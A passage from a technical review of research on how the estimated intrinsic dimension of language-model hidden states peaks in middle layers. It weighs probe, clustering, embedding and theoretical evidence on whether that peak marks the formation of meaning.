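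These layer numbers depend on how the peak's edges are defined. The peak ends at an inflection point after the maximum and starts at a matching height on the rising side. Suppose the estimate climbs to 30 at layer 12 and then falls, most steeply at layer 18, where it is 20. The peak ends at layer 18 and starts at the first layer on the way up with an estimate of at least 20, say layer 8. The paper's wording specifies the last such layer before the maximum, but on a steady climb that would always be the layer right next to the maximum, which does not fit the wide spans the paper reports.

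Under this rule, the start of the peak depends on how the curve comes down. If the curve in the example fell most steeply at layer 15, where the estimate was still 26, the start would move from layer 8 to perhaps layer 10, even though the first twelve layers were unchanged. An early onset can therefore partly reflect what happens after the peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a slightly different rule, which places the boundaries of the peak at the nearest inflection point on each side of the maximum.

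### Shuffled text and untrained models

Attention adds context to the last token's hidden state, which could raise the dimension estimate for any input, meaningful or not. Cheng and colleagues tested this by putting all the tokens of a corpus in random order and then cutting it into twenty-token texts. This preserved how often each token occurred but destroyed grammar and coherence. The estimates stayed low at every layer. Shuffled text supplies as many tokens of context as ordinary text, so adding context is not enough to produce the full peak. The peak must depend on some structure in the text that the model has learned to use.

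The gap does not seem to come from the different values of $k$ they often used for ordinary and shuffled text. On the novels, they used the same $k$ for both in OPT (16) and Pythia (32), and they report that ordinary text still peaked significantly higher.

Another possible explanation involves the last word of each text. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that each broke off at a noun, and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. The dimension estimates changed a great deal, because passages that end in the same word lie close together. Take an estimator that compares the 32nd and 64th neighbours, as Cheng and colleagues typically did:

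| Different final nouns | Passages per noun | Where the two neighbours can lie |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Both can end in the same noun as the passage |
| 250 | 40 | The 32nd can, but the 64th must end in another noun |
| 2,500 | 4 | Both must end in another noun |

With 25 nouns, the estimate describes how a single word's representation varies with its context, whereas with 2,500 it is higher and describes how the model arranges different words. This effect can reverse a comparison. In natural text, passages ending in nouns had a higher estimated dimension than passages ending in prepositions, but the prepositions had the higher estimate when Osman and colleagues used 25 different words of each kind, equally often.

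Shuffling a corpus doesn't change how often each token occurs, so the ordinary and shuffled texts should end in much the same mix of tokens. The number of different last tokens therefore cannot easily explain the gap in intrinsic dimension between them. It could affect comparisons between corpora, however, and Cheng and colleagues' lower estimates for novels may partly reflect a narrower vocabulary.

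Results on shuffled text don't show whether the peak comes from analysing meaning or from weighing possible continuations. Shuffling removes a text's meaning, but it also makes the next token impossible to predict, so the peak would shrink in either case.

Untrained models had no peak. Cheng and colleagues followed its growth in Pythia, whose developers released copies saved during training. Between steps 512 and 143,000, the estimates rose at every layer and the profile became more sharply peaked. On two of the three corpora, they used $k = 4$ at step 512 and 32 or more later. Noise tends to raise estimates in small neighbourhoods, so the smaller $k$ at step 512 is more likely to have hidden some of the growth than to have created it.

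*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* repeated the analysis on eight training checkpoints of the same Pythia model. The layer with the highest estimated intrinsic dimension changed during training before settling at layer 13. Because the architecture stayed the same, it cannot by itself determine which layer has the peak.

The growth of the peak shows only that the peak is learned, because training changes more than a model's grasp of meaning. Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues (2025), who also studied models during training, found a more specific link to meaning. According to the summary in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), nonlinear intrinsic dimension tracked how models combine the meanings of parts into a whole, while linear dimension tracked more superficial properties of the input. This supports using a neighbour-based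 measure, although a link that develops over training does not show at which layer meaning forms.

### Comparing layers and models

Cheng and colleagues next used information imbalance to measure how well neighbours at each layer predict neighbours at the first. Prediction was poorest around the dimension peak, where the imbalance reached a local maximum, though this pattern was less clear in OLMo. They concluded that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation and capture something more abstract.

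The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. The first layer is a poor record of a text's wording, since the last token has gathered almost no context there. A high imbalance mainly shows that the texts are no longer arranged as they were in the first layer. Osman and colleagues' results also suggest that the last word keeps a strong influence through the middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, they measured the share of a passage's nearest neighbours that ended in the same noun, counting no more neighbours than there were passages with that ending. The share stayed close to 1 through the early and middle layers, then fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers in the samples with the largest number of different nouns. The two studies used different models and texts, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the middle layers have discarded what the first layer held.

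In a second comparison, Cheng and colleagues measured each layer's forward scope, the number of layers immediately after it that had an imbalance of 0.1 or less when predicted from it. Forward scope has to shrink with depth because fewer layers remain, but it also dipped at the dimension peak. They took this to mean that the peak layers hold similar information to one another, but different information from later layers.

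The dip is compatible with a change of function, but it depends on where the cutoff lies. Baroni and colleagues cite simulations in which an imbalance of 0.1 corresponds to two representations that share 90% of their features, so layers just beyond the cutoff may still share most of their information. Cheng and colleagues also found no clear relation between the peak and how well each layer predicts the last layer, which makes it harder to argue that output preparation starts where the peak ends.

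Cheng and colleagues computed the imbalance between every layer of one model and every layer of another, and found that the closest matches were mostly between layers in the two models' peaks. The peak layers of OPT and Pythia matched very closely in both directions, even though OPT's peak starts about ten layers later. If similarity depended only on relative depth, layers at the same relative depth should have matched best. The peak therefore seems to mark a comparable state in both models, whichever layers produce it.

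Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, the two models with the highest estimated dimension, also predicted neighbours in other models better than the reverse. This fits the idea that their peak layers hold extra information. However, there were also close matches outside the peaks, especially in comparisons with OLMo. Cheng and colleagues suggest that high dimension may be sufficient for similarity between models but not necessary.

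### What the probes find

The probes connect the peak to language. Cheng and colleagues trained each probe, a classifier with one hidden layer of 200 units, five times with different random starting values. When they also trained the probes on randomly reassigned labels, accuracy stayed at chance, so the probes were not powerful enough to memorise arbitrary answers.

On the surface tasks, accuracy fell as dimension rose. The accuracy of the sentence-length probe dropped sharply at the start of the peak or shortly before it. The probe that tested which words a text contained lost much of its accuracy after the first few layers, most clearly while dimension was rising, and recovered somewhat after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that information about particular words returns because the model has to output a particular word.

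On the abstract tasks, accuracy rose to its maximum, or close to it, within the peak. It then stayed fairly constant, except in OLMo, where it rose late on some tasks alongside a second dimension peak. This suggests that abstract information first becomes easy to extract at the peak and stays available in later layers, even as dimension falls.

They also trained linear classifiers on two practical tasks, detecting the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. They left the language models unchanged, since retraining them might have altered the dimension they wanted to study. Accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the peak and stayed high. These results are useful because neither task came from the collection of artificially edited sentences, although sentiment and toxicity often depend on a few telling words.

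The match in timing is weak evidence in most of the models, because the peak is so wide that an accuracy curve levelling off anywhere in the middle layers would probably do so inside it. OPT is a better test because its peak spans only about seven layers and comes much later. The probe results came later too. Accuracy on sentence length stayed fairly stable until the peak began, and accuracy on the abstract tasks did not level off until the peak. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the peak and the changes in probe accuracy are linked, but it comes from one model.

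Cheng and colleagues left out five tasks from the same collection. Two relied on automatic grammatical analyses and gave results that were hard to interpret. The other three tested for verb tense and for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Accuracy on these three was close to its ceiling across the layers, and Cheng and colleagues suspected that accidental regularities in the data made them too easy. They may be right, but the results could also mean that some grammatical information is easy to extract well before the peak. If so, the model would not switch to abstract information all at once.

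Later work supports the gain in semantic information at the peak better than the loss of surface information there. Baroni and colleagues repeated the three abstract tasks on six models. The results were somewhat noisy, but accuracy again tended to rise to its maximum within the peak. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* likewise found semantic information easiest to extract around the peak. Surface information became harder to extract across the layers, but this decline was unrelated to the peak, so it may be gradual.

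### Does an earlier peak mean a better model?

Cheng and colleagues report that models with an earlier peak predict text better. They measured prediction by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a corpus, so lower values are better. Across the 15 combinations of five models and three corpora, the rank correlation between surprisal and the start of the peak was 0.65 ($p = 0.01$). They propose that a model that finishes analysing its input early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

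The $p$-value matches what the usual formula gives for 15 independent observations, but these are not independent, because each model appears three times and its peak starts at nearly the same layer on every corpus. There are only five models to compare. With five observations, a rank correlation of 0.7 has a two-sided $p$-value of 0.23, and one of 0.6 has a $p$-value of 0.35.

One unusual model could produce much of the correlation. If OPT had the latest peak and the highest surprisal on all three corpora, and the other twelve model-corpus combinations showed no relation, the expected rank correlation would still be about 0.48. The rule for locating the start of the peak also adds uncertainty, because the other four models' peaks start within a layer or two of one another and rank correlation ignores the size of differences.

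The evidence on peak height is weaker. Higher peaks tended to accompany lower surprisal (correlation −0.46, $p = 0.09$), which Cheng and colleagues call a marginal tendency. Differences between the corpora could explain part of it. The novels gave lower peaks in every model, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the novels resemble the training data least. If the models also predict the novels worse for that reason, low peaks and high surprisal would occur together even if neither depended on model quality.

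A fairer test would compare many models with the same architecture and training data, so that differences in onset could not come from the model family. The present results justify testing the relation but do not establish it.

### Which later studies find the peak

The peak has replicated well. Baroni and colleagues found it again in six models, using longer texts and estimating dimension with TwoNN instead of GRIDE. Three of the models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B and OLMo-2-13B) were either absent from the original study or newer versions of models in it. Osman and colleagues found the peak in Qwen3-8B at six scales, whether or not the texts shared their last word. They regard it as a real property of how representations change across layers, but warn against reading much into the absolute dimension estimates.

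*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) extends the result to much smaller models. Mabrok used the hidden states of all tokens in a sample of Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 vectors at each layer, instead of one vector per text. TwoNN gave peaks between 19.2 and 22.1 in all six models, although the length of the hidden state ranged from 768 to 2,048. The rise and fall is therefore not limited to last-token representations. The peak heights are less certain because the samples were small and vectors from the same passage are not independent.

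| Study | Models with a middle-layer peak | Hidden states used | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B; Pythia-2.8B, 6.9B and 12B | Last token of 20-token texts | GRIDE |
| Baroni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B | Last token of 100-word texts | TwoNN |
| Osman and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Final word after at least three sentences of context | GRIDE at six scales |
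| Mabrok | GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B | All tokens | TwoNN and maximum likelihood |

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* adds more OPT and Pythia models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and models trained on speech. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses GRIDE and also finds a high-dimensional phase. It reports that the layers after that phase best predict brain activity.

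Much of this work comes from the same group of researchers. Emily Cheng and Marco Baroni worked on both the original paper and the follow-up with six models. Baroni also wrote the paper on last words, with Arwa Osman and Iuri Macocco, who had worked on the original paper too. Mabrok's results are a useful outside check. But all of these studies use neighbour-based estimators, so they confirm only the shape of the curve.

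The evidence for the second, late peak is weaker. Baroni and colleagues saw one in only three of their six models. Osman and colleagues produced a sharp late peak by choosing samples in which the number of passages per noun was close to the estimator's neighbourhood size. In the last layers, passages ending in the same noun cluster less tightly, so more of each passage's neighbours end in other nouns and the estimate jumps. They conclude that this late peak is an artefact. Ordinary corpora contain both common and rare last words, so the same effect could contribute to the late peaks in other studies, although Osman and colleagues did not test those studies' texts.

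### The missing causal evidence

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not establish a clear causal connection between dimension and language processing. To test for one, they propose removing layers inside and outside the peak, and restricting the dimension of particular layers while the model processes text.

Baroni and colleagues carried out the first kind. They removed one layer at a time, passed the hidden states straight to the next layer, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Their main test used sentences with four clauses, either nested one inside another with "that" or joined side by side with "and". In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak changed the prediction unusually often, and predictions were generally more sensitive for nested sentences than for flat ones. In Qwen, this effect appeared just after the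 peak, and only for nested sentences. In Gemma, it appeared late in the peak but was stronger for flat sentences.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the peak layers matter for handling complex structure, but it does not extend to the other sentences tested. When the position of a relative clause varied, or when it was unclear which noun the clause described, no layer stood out except at the very beginning and end of the network. If the peak layers did the main analysis of every sentence, we might expect removing them to disturb these predictions too, though neighbouring layers may compensate for a missing one.

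Removing a layer takes away everything the layer does, not just its high dimension, so it cannot show whether high dimension itself matters. Dimension may simply rise as a side effect when a model extracts many kinds of information. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* favours this view, partly because random features with a higher estimated dimension than the models' best layers predicted brain activity much worse. Baroni and colleagues describe their layer removals as a proof of concept and say the most important aim for future work is to explain the link between dimension and linguistic complexity mechanistically. Cheng and colleagues' second proposed experiment, restricting dimension directly, would test that link more closely.

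## The case that meaning gathers after the peak, where dimension falls

The probes that support an abstraction phase come close to their best accuracy within the dimension peak and remain about as accurate in later layers. On a rival reading, the peak is only preparation, in which the early layers spread the inputs over many dimensions and make it easier for later layers to pick out the features that matter. The model then discards the rest, and inputs with similar meanings end up close together in a compact representation.

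In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) compare the expansion to kernel methods, which make a problem easier by adding nonlinear functions of the original inputs. They compare the whole network to an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio worked on both this paper and the one by Cheng and colleagues, so the two readings come from overlapping teams.

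### Proteins and images

Most of the evidence in Valeriani and colleagues' paper comes from protein and image models, not language models. ESM-2 learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT predicts an image pixel by pixel. Valeriani and colleagues studied three sizes of each, averaged the vectors at all positions so that each protein or image became one point, and estimated dimension with TwoNN.

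In ESM-2, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again near the output. In Image GPT, the estimate peaked at between 25 and 32 and had fallen to about 22 at a relative depth of 0.4. The two larger image models then had a second, shallower peak.

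To find the layers where content was clearest, they measured neighbourhood overlap, the fraction of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same known label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with a common ancestor and similar structure. They excluded neighbours from the same family, a narrower group, so a high score required the model to place proteins with very different sequences close together. The overlap grew smoothly during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images from 300 classes, it was highest at a relative depth of about 0.4, reaching 0.15 in the smallest model and 0.35 in the largest, compared with about 0.003 for random neighbours.

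The training history also fits the idea of preparation. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, the peak formed early in training, and the plateau fell to low dimension only later. Valeriani and colleagues link this compression to the emergence of meaningful structure. Their training curves show only dimension, however, not whether the protein groups became clearer at the same time.

The protein results are strong evidence that neighbours reflect content best after the expansion. They do not show that content appears only then, because the overlap was already growing during the peak. The smallest image model also weakens the link to a dip in dimension, because its overlap was highest at about the same depth as in the larger models even though its dimension curve has a single hump.

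Their work on language was small, and they call it preliminary. They tested GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-70B on one collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. GPT-2 XL had no second peak like the one in Image GPT. Llama-2-70B had three peaks with two dips between them, and neighbouring sentences shared a sentiment label most often at the first dip, at a relative depth of 0.3. This agrees with the protein and image results, but it comes from one type of label in one model, and a curve with two dips has two places where a match could occur. A relative depth of 0.3 would also lie well inside the peak that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, which runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

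### Subjects before the peak, answers after it

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied models answering 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They examined the last token of each prompt, where the model has to produce the letter A, B, C or D. They compared models given no solved examples, models given up to five (few-shot learning), and models with extra training on the task (fine-tuning).

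In Llama-3-8B, the GRIDE estimate rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a maximum near layer 16 of 32, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The maximum was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning, but its position hardly changed.

They then looked for dense clusters of prompts and compared these with the subjects and the answers. They scored each comparison with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. With five examples in the prompt, the clusters matched the subjects best in the first few layers, with scores of 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B. In 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, more than 80% of the prompts came from a single subject. After the peak, only 10 to 20 clusters remained. In the fine-tuned models, the later clusters matched the answer letters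 with scores of about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B and 0.45 in Llama-3-70B.

The peak therefore does separate two kinds of organisation, but in the opposite order to the one the rival reading requires. A question's subject is much closer to its meaning than its answer letter is, since a chemistry question and a law question can both have the answer "B". If the subject is clearest in layer 4 and the letter becomes clear only after layer 16, then the organisation that gathers after the peak reflects the model's output.

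The high subject scores could arise because prompts with shared wording cluster together. The examples came from a set with only five per subject. If each question's examples came from its own subject, as is usual for this benchmark, all the five-example prompts in a subject contained the same five examples. Without examples, the subject score in Llama-3-8B was only about 0.25, but it still stayed near its highest level until about layer 13, before the maximum in dimension.

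The division also does not depend on a dimension peak. Llama-2-7B had no peak on these questions, but its clusters changed in the same two stages as the other models' clusters.

### When the answer becomes readable

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, extended the work on multiple-choice questions to 28 models, with tasks that included grammar, sentiment, and cause and effect. To find the layer at which a model's answer settles, they used the logit lens, which takes the matrix that normally converts the final hidden state into next-token scores and applies it at each layer. They then checked how often the correct option scored highest.

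For most models, accuracy rose sharply at around the dimension peak or just after it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model compresses its information shortly before it commits to an answer, though they describe the evidence as correlational. The peak appeared only where accuracy rose well above the baseline, so it seems to accompany successful processing of the question. It was sharp on questions about cause and effect and flatter on science and technology questions, where the researchers saw no prominent compression.

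The rise in accuracy may not mark the moment when the model understands the question, for two reasons. First, the logit lens can find an answer only once it is in the form that the output matrix decodes. A model might compute the answer at layer 12 but convert it into that form only at layer 18, where the lens would first detect it. Second, the hump was clearest in the MLP updates, whereas the accuracy scores came from the hidden states, whose dimension changed more smoothly. The dimension of the updates can fall without an equal fall in the dimension of the accumulated representation.

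Arithmetic problems gave the opposite pattern. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy started to rise just after the dimension of the hidden states reached a low point. Compression before the answer may therefore be more typical of choosing among a few given options than of other tasks.

### Which layers give the best embeddings

An embedding is a vector that represents a text for purposes such as search or classification. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer's embeddings on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

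They connect this to a "compression valley", a range of middle layers with low prompt entropy. Prompt entropy is the spectral entropy of the token vectors within one prompt, calculated without subtracting their average. In Pythia-410M, it fell steeply in the middle layers. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. The earlier *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a related pattern in Llama-3-8B, where lower entropy in the intermediate layers was associated with better MMLU results (correlation −0.43).

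Prompt entropy measures how spread out the tokens are within each text, not how far the texts are from one another, so this result may not support the idea that compression produces meaning. If ten texts each had all their token vectors at a single point, and the ten points lay in ten perpendicular directions, prompt entropy would be zero even though the texts would be as spread out as ten texts can be. The tokens within each text can therefore draw together in the same layers where the texts move apart, and a compression valley can coincide with a dimension peak.

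Measuring one cloud rather than the other can reverse a result. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension of the tokens within single prompts. Shuffling the tokens raised the estimate, but in Cheng and colleagues' comparison of whole texts, shuffling lowered it.

Middle layers can give the best embeddings even without a deep valley in entropy. Skean and colleagues found this in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and in Mamba, which processes text without attention. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers, and Mamba's was fairly flat. Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to training a model to predict its input in order, partly because an image model trained this way had a valley and four other image models did not. But Mamba is also trained to predict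 the next token, so the training objective cannot be the whole explanation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the valley to a few very large activations, in which case the valley alone would be a poor sign of meaning.

The embedding scores do show that the last layer is rarely the best place to look for content. But a best layer near the middle could lie inside the dimension peak or just after it, and a comparison with the last layer cannot distinguish the two. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of the DNA sequence model Evo, offers more specific evidence against the idea that meaning gathers after the peak. It recommends layer 10, where effective rank is near its peak, just before the representation compresses. However, effective rank is a linear measure,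 and numerical stability also influenced the choice.

### What the two readings disagree about

Part of the disagreement comes from how the end of the peak is defined. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, the first stretch of falling dimension still belongs to the peak. Valeriani and colleagues describe content as emerging gradually while dimension falls. A layer in that first stretch can therefore count as evidence both that meaning gathers at the peak and that it gathers afterward.

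The real conflict is about what happens next. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the probes have little left to gain once dimension has fallen. In Valeriani and colleagues' protein models, the neighbours are at their best there, and they get much worse near the output. Their methods differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Vector for each input | Input | Test of content | Where the content is clearest |
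|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Average over positions | Proteins and images; some film-review sentences | Labels of nearest neighbours | After the first peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token | Plain text for dimension; labelled sentences, reviews and comments for the probes | Trained classifiers | From the peak onwards |
| Doimo and colleagues | Last token | Exam questions with answer options | Clusters compared with labels | Subject before the peak, answer after it |
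| Joshi and colleagues | Last token | Mostly multiple-choice questions | Logit lens | Usually just after the peak |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that averaging and the nearest-neighbour test partly explain why their results differ from Valeriani and colleagues'. The nearest-neighbour test is the more likely cause, because a trained probe can use information that has almost no effect on distances.

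Suppose a layer represents each of 10,000 film reviews with a sentiment coordinate of +1 or −1 and 100 other coordinates that vary independently with variance 1. A linear probe can read the sentiment perfectly. But two random reviews have a squared distance of about 200 on the other coordinates, and opposite sentiments add only 4, so only about 70% of reviews would have a nearest neighbour with the same sentiment, compared with 50% by chance. If a later layer drops 98 of the other coordinates, the dimension falls from 100 to 2 and nearly every review's nearest neighbour shares its sentiment, but the probe is no more accurate.

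Both readings could therefore be right. Meaning might become available at the peak but start to dominate the distances between texts only after the model has removed other variation. This would explain why probe accuracy stays level while neighbourhood overlap keeps rising. This account fits Doimo and colleagues' results less well, because their clusters also depend on distances and matched the subjects best before the peak.

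None of these studies applies both a trained classifier and a distance-based test to the same labels and layers of a language model while also reporting its dimension profile. Skean and colleagues' tasks include classification, which uses a trained classifier, and clustering, which relies on distances, but the labels differ from task to task. For Image GPT, Valeriani and colleagues cite earlier linear probes that also favoured intermediate layers, but this agreement is too coarse to distinguish the peak from the dip after it.

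### Averaged tokens or the last token

Averaging could also matter because, in later layers, the last token's hidden state is specialised for predicting one particular next word. An average over all positions combines information used to predict many next words, most of which are in the text itself, so it could remain a good summary of the text in those layers. The drawback in models that read from left to right is that the average includes early positions, which have access to little of the text. ESM-2 does not have this problem, since every position can draw on the whole protein.

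Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, come closest to testing this choice alone. They ran English sentences and their Italian translations through DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. At each layer, they used information imbalance to measure how well the neighbours of the English sentences predicted those of the translations. They compared the last token, the average of several tokens, and the same tokens joined into one long vector. They left out the final two tokens of each sentence, which were always punctuation.

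Averaging over tokens improved prediction, and in deep layers prediction kept improving as more tokens were included. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that meaning is spread over many tokens. Prediction was best in the central layers with all three methods. If this holds for other models, averaging alone is unlikely to explain why one group places meaning at the peak and another after it. However, Acevedo and colleagues did not measure how averaging changes the dimension profile, which could shift even if the best layers do not.

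The benefit of averaging also depends on which tokens are averaged. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B image captions and compared its final-layer vectors with an image model's vectors for the matching pictures. Averaging over the text that Qwen3 generated in response gave a better match than any single token did, but averaging over the prompt's tokens was no better than using the best tokens near the end. Their main comparison covers only the final layer, so it cannot show whether averaging changes the depth at which meaning is clearest. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that last-token results for colour descriptions could be unstable and differ between models, while two ways of pooling all the tokens gave similar results.

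Valeriani and colleagues checked how averaging activations affects the dimension profile, but in an image classifier. Averaging lowered the estimates and kept the profile's general shape. They compared the average with the full set of activations, so they did not test whether using the last token instead of an average changes the profile.

### Kind of data and kind of prompt

Proteins and images could also behave differently from language. ESM-2 fills gaps using context from both sides, whereas the language models in this dispute predict the next token. But the sentiment result for Llama-2-70B resembles the image results, which suggests that the type of data is not the whole explanation. That experiment also used averaged tokens and nearest neighbours, so we can't tell which of the shared methods produced the resemblance.

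The type of prompt probably explains much of the compression in the multiple-choice studies. A model choosing between four letters can discard most of what distinguishes one question from another, while a model continuing an unfinished sentence needs to keep more because many continuations are possible. Doimo and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the model and questions the same, and the peak in Llama-3-8B changed in height but stayed near layer 16. But all their prompts asked for a letter, so they did not compare a question with ordinary text.

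A direct test would use one language model and one set of labelled texts, and calculate the dimension profile once from last-token vectors and once from vectors averaged over tokens. It would then apply a trained probe and a nearest-neighbour test to each set of vectors, first with the plain texts and then with the same texts inside a question. If the probe's results levelled off at the peak while the nearest-neighbour results kept improving as dimension fell, the use of the nearest-neighbour test would explain the conflict. If both kept improving after the peak, the view that meaning gathers there would have much better support in language than it has now.

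## The case that the peak does not measure dimension

Cheng and colleagues and Valeriani and colleagues disagree about where meaning forms, but both treat the rise in estimated dimension as a real rise in dimension. In a paper for the machine-learning conference AISTATS 2026, Schulte and Rügamer argue that this is a mistake, because a layer of an ordinary neural network cannot raise the dimension of the data that passes through it. They conclude that the rising estimates must reflect something else. They accept the measured curves, which they reproduce in three language models.

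### Why a layer cannot raise dimension

The argument starts from an exact definition. Take one hidden state $x$, and let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of it. In a $d$-dimensional cloud, this share is about $Cr^d$ when $r$ is small, where $C$ is a constant. Its logarithm is $\ln C + d\ln r$. Dividing by $\ln r$ and letting $r$ shrink to zero leaves $d$, because $\ln r$ grows without limit in size while $\ln C$ stays fixed. This limit is the pointwise dimension:

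$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}$$

Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN and the older maximum-likelihood estimator approach this quantity as the sample grows, and they note that GRIDE has the same target.

The argument also needs a cap on stretching. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that, for any two inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \leq L\,\|x - y\|$$

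Linear layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions all have this property, and a chain of Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz too.

Now take all the points within a small distance $\rho$ of $x$. After the layer, they lie within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as large a share of the data as the original ball did. With $\nu$ for the distribution after the layer,

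$$\nu(B(f(x), L\rho)) \geq \mu(B(x,\rho))$$

Take logarithms and divide both sides by $\ln(L\rho)$. This is negative once $\rho$ is small enough, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\ln \nu(B(f(x), L\rho))}{\ln (L\rho)} \leq \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\ln L + \ln \rho}$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\ln L$ becomes negligible beside $\ln\rho$, so the left side approaches the dimension after the layer and the right side approaches the dimension before it. The dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next.

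The proof deals with one point at a time, so it also covers data that lie on several separate surfaces of different dimension. Schulte and Rügamer checked this case in ResNet-34, an image classifier, by analysing each category of image separately. The estimates still rose across the layers, so the rise does not come from mixing categories.

The theorem also undermines a common defence of the estimates. Researchers know that neighbour-based estimators return values that are too low in high dimension, and they often treat those values as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer scattered 5,000 points evenly in balls of known dimension and found that the underestimation grew drastically with the true dimension. Consistent underestimation would do little harm if a rising estimate still meant a rising dimension. But if the true dimension can only stay level or fall, a rising estimate gets the direction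 of change wrong as well as the value.

### Attention and the last token

Standard self-attention is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs, because no single constant caps how much it can stretch very large ones. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set, so Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to bounded inputs. This restriction matters little because models such as Llama normalise each vector before attention, which already limits its length.

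A bigger difficulty is that the theorem does not apply to the clouds of last-token states before and after a layer, because the new state is not a function of the old last-token state alone. The layer computes the new state from the states at every position, so two texts can have identical last-token states before the layer and different ones after it.

A small example shows that the last token's true dimension can rise. Suppose every text has two tokens, with state $(u, 0)$ at the first and $(v, 0)$ at the last, where $u$ and $v$ vary independently between 0 and 1. An attention layer copies $u$ into the last position, whose state becomes $(v, u)$. The last-token states have gone from one dimension to two, although the layer at most doubles the distance between any two texts, measured over both positions. The two positions taken together have two dimensions before and after the layer, as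 the theorem requires.

The theorem thus limits the dimension of the whole sequence of states. The last token's dimension can never exceed that of the whole sequence, but it can rise within that limit as attention brings in context. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence on earlier positions, yet they treat the rising last-token curves as contradicting the theorem. Their tests on vision transformers have the same problem because they used an extra position called the CLS token. The CLS token starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension is zero until attention brings in information about the image. The theorem does apply directly to classifiers like ResNet-34, where they measured the full output of each layer.

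### Texts as separate points

Schulte and Rügamer give a second argument, specific to language models, that avoids this problem. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many texts of each length, and all possible texts are countable, meaning they can be put in a list. Each text gives one last-token state per layer, so the possible states at a layer are countable too. Any such set has pointwise dimension zero, because a ball around a point of positive probability always contains at least that point's probability, however small the ball is.

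This argument is correct and needs no assumption about Lipschitz layers. Under the strict definition, the hidden states of a language model have dimension zero at every layer, so any estimate of 15 is wrong.

The drawback is that the limiting dimension can no longer distinguish one layer from another. It would also be zero for almost anything on a computer. TwoNN gave 2.01 for Facco and colleagues' simulated Swiss roll, but the roll's coordinates have finitely many digits, so it too has finitely many possible points. Schulte and Rügamer anticipate a version of this objection for digital images and reply that pixels approximate a continuous scene, whereas nothing lies between one word and the next. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't affect an estimator. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ texts of twenty tokens, and a sample of 10,000 contains no information about whether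 the gaps between neighbours would eventually fill in.

### A strip that looks like a line

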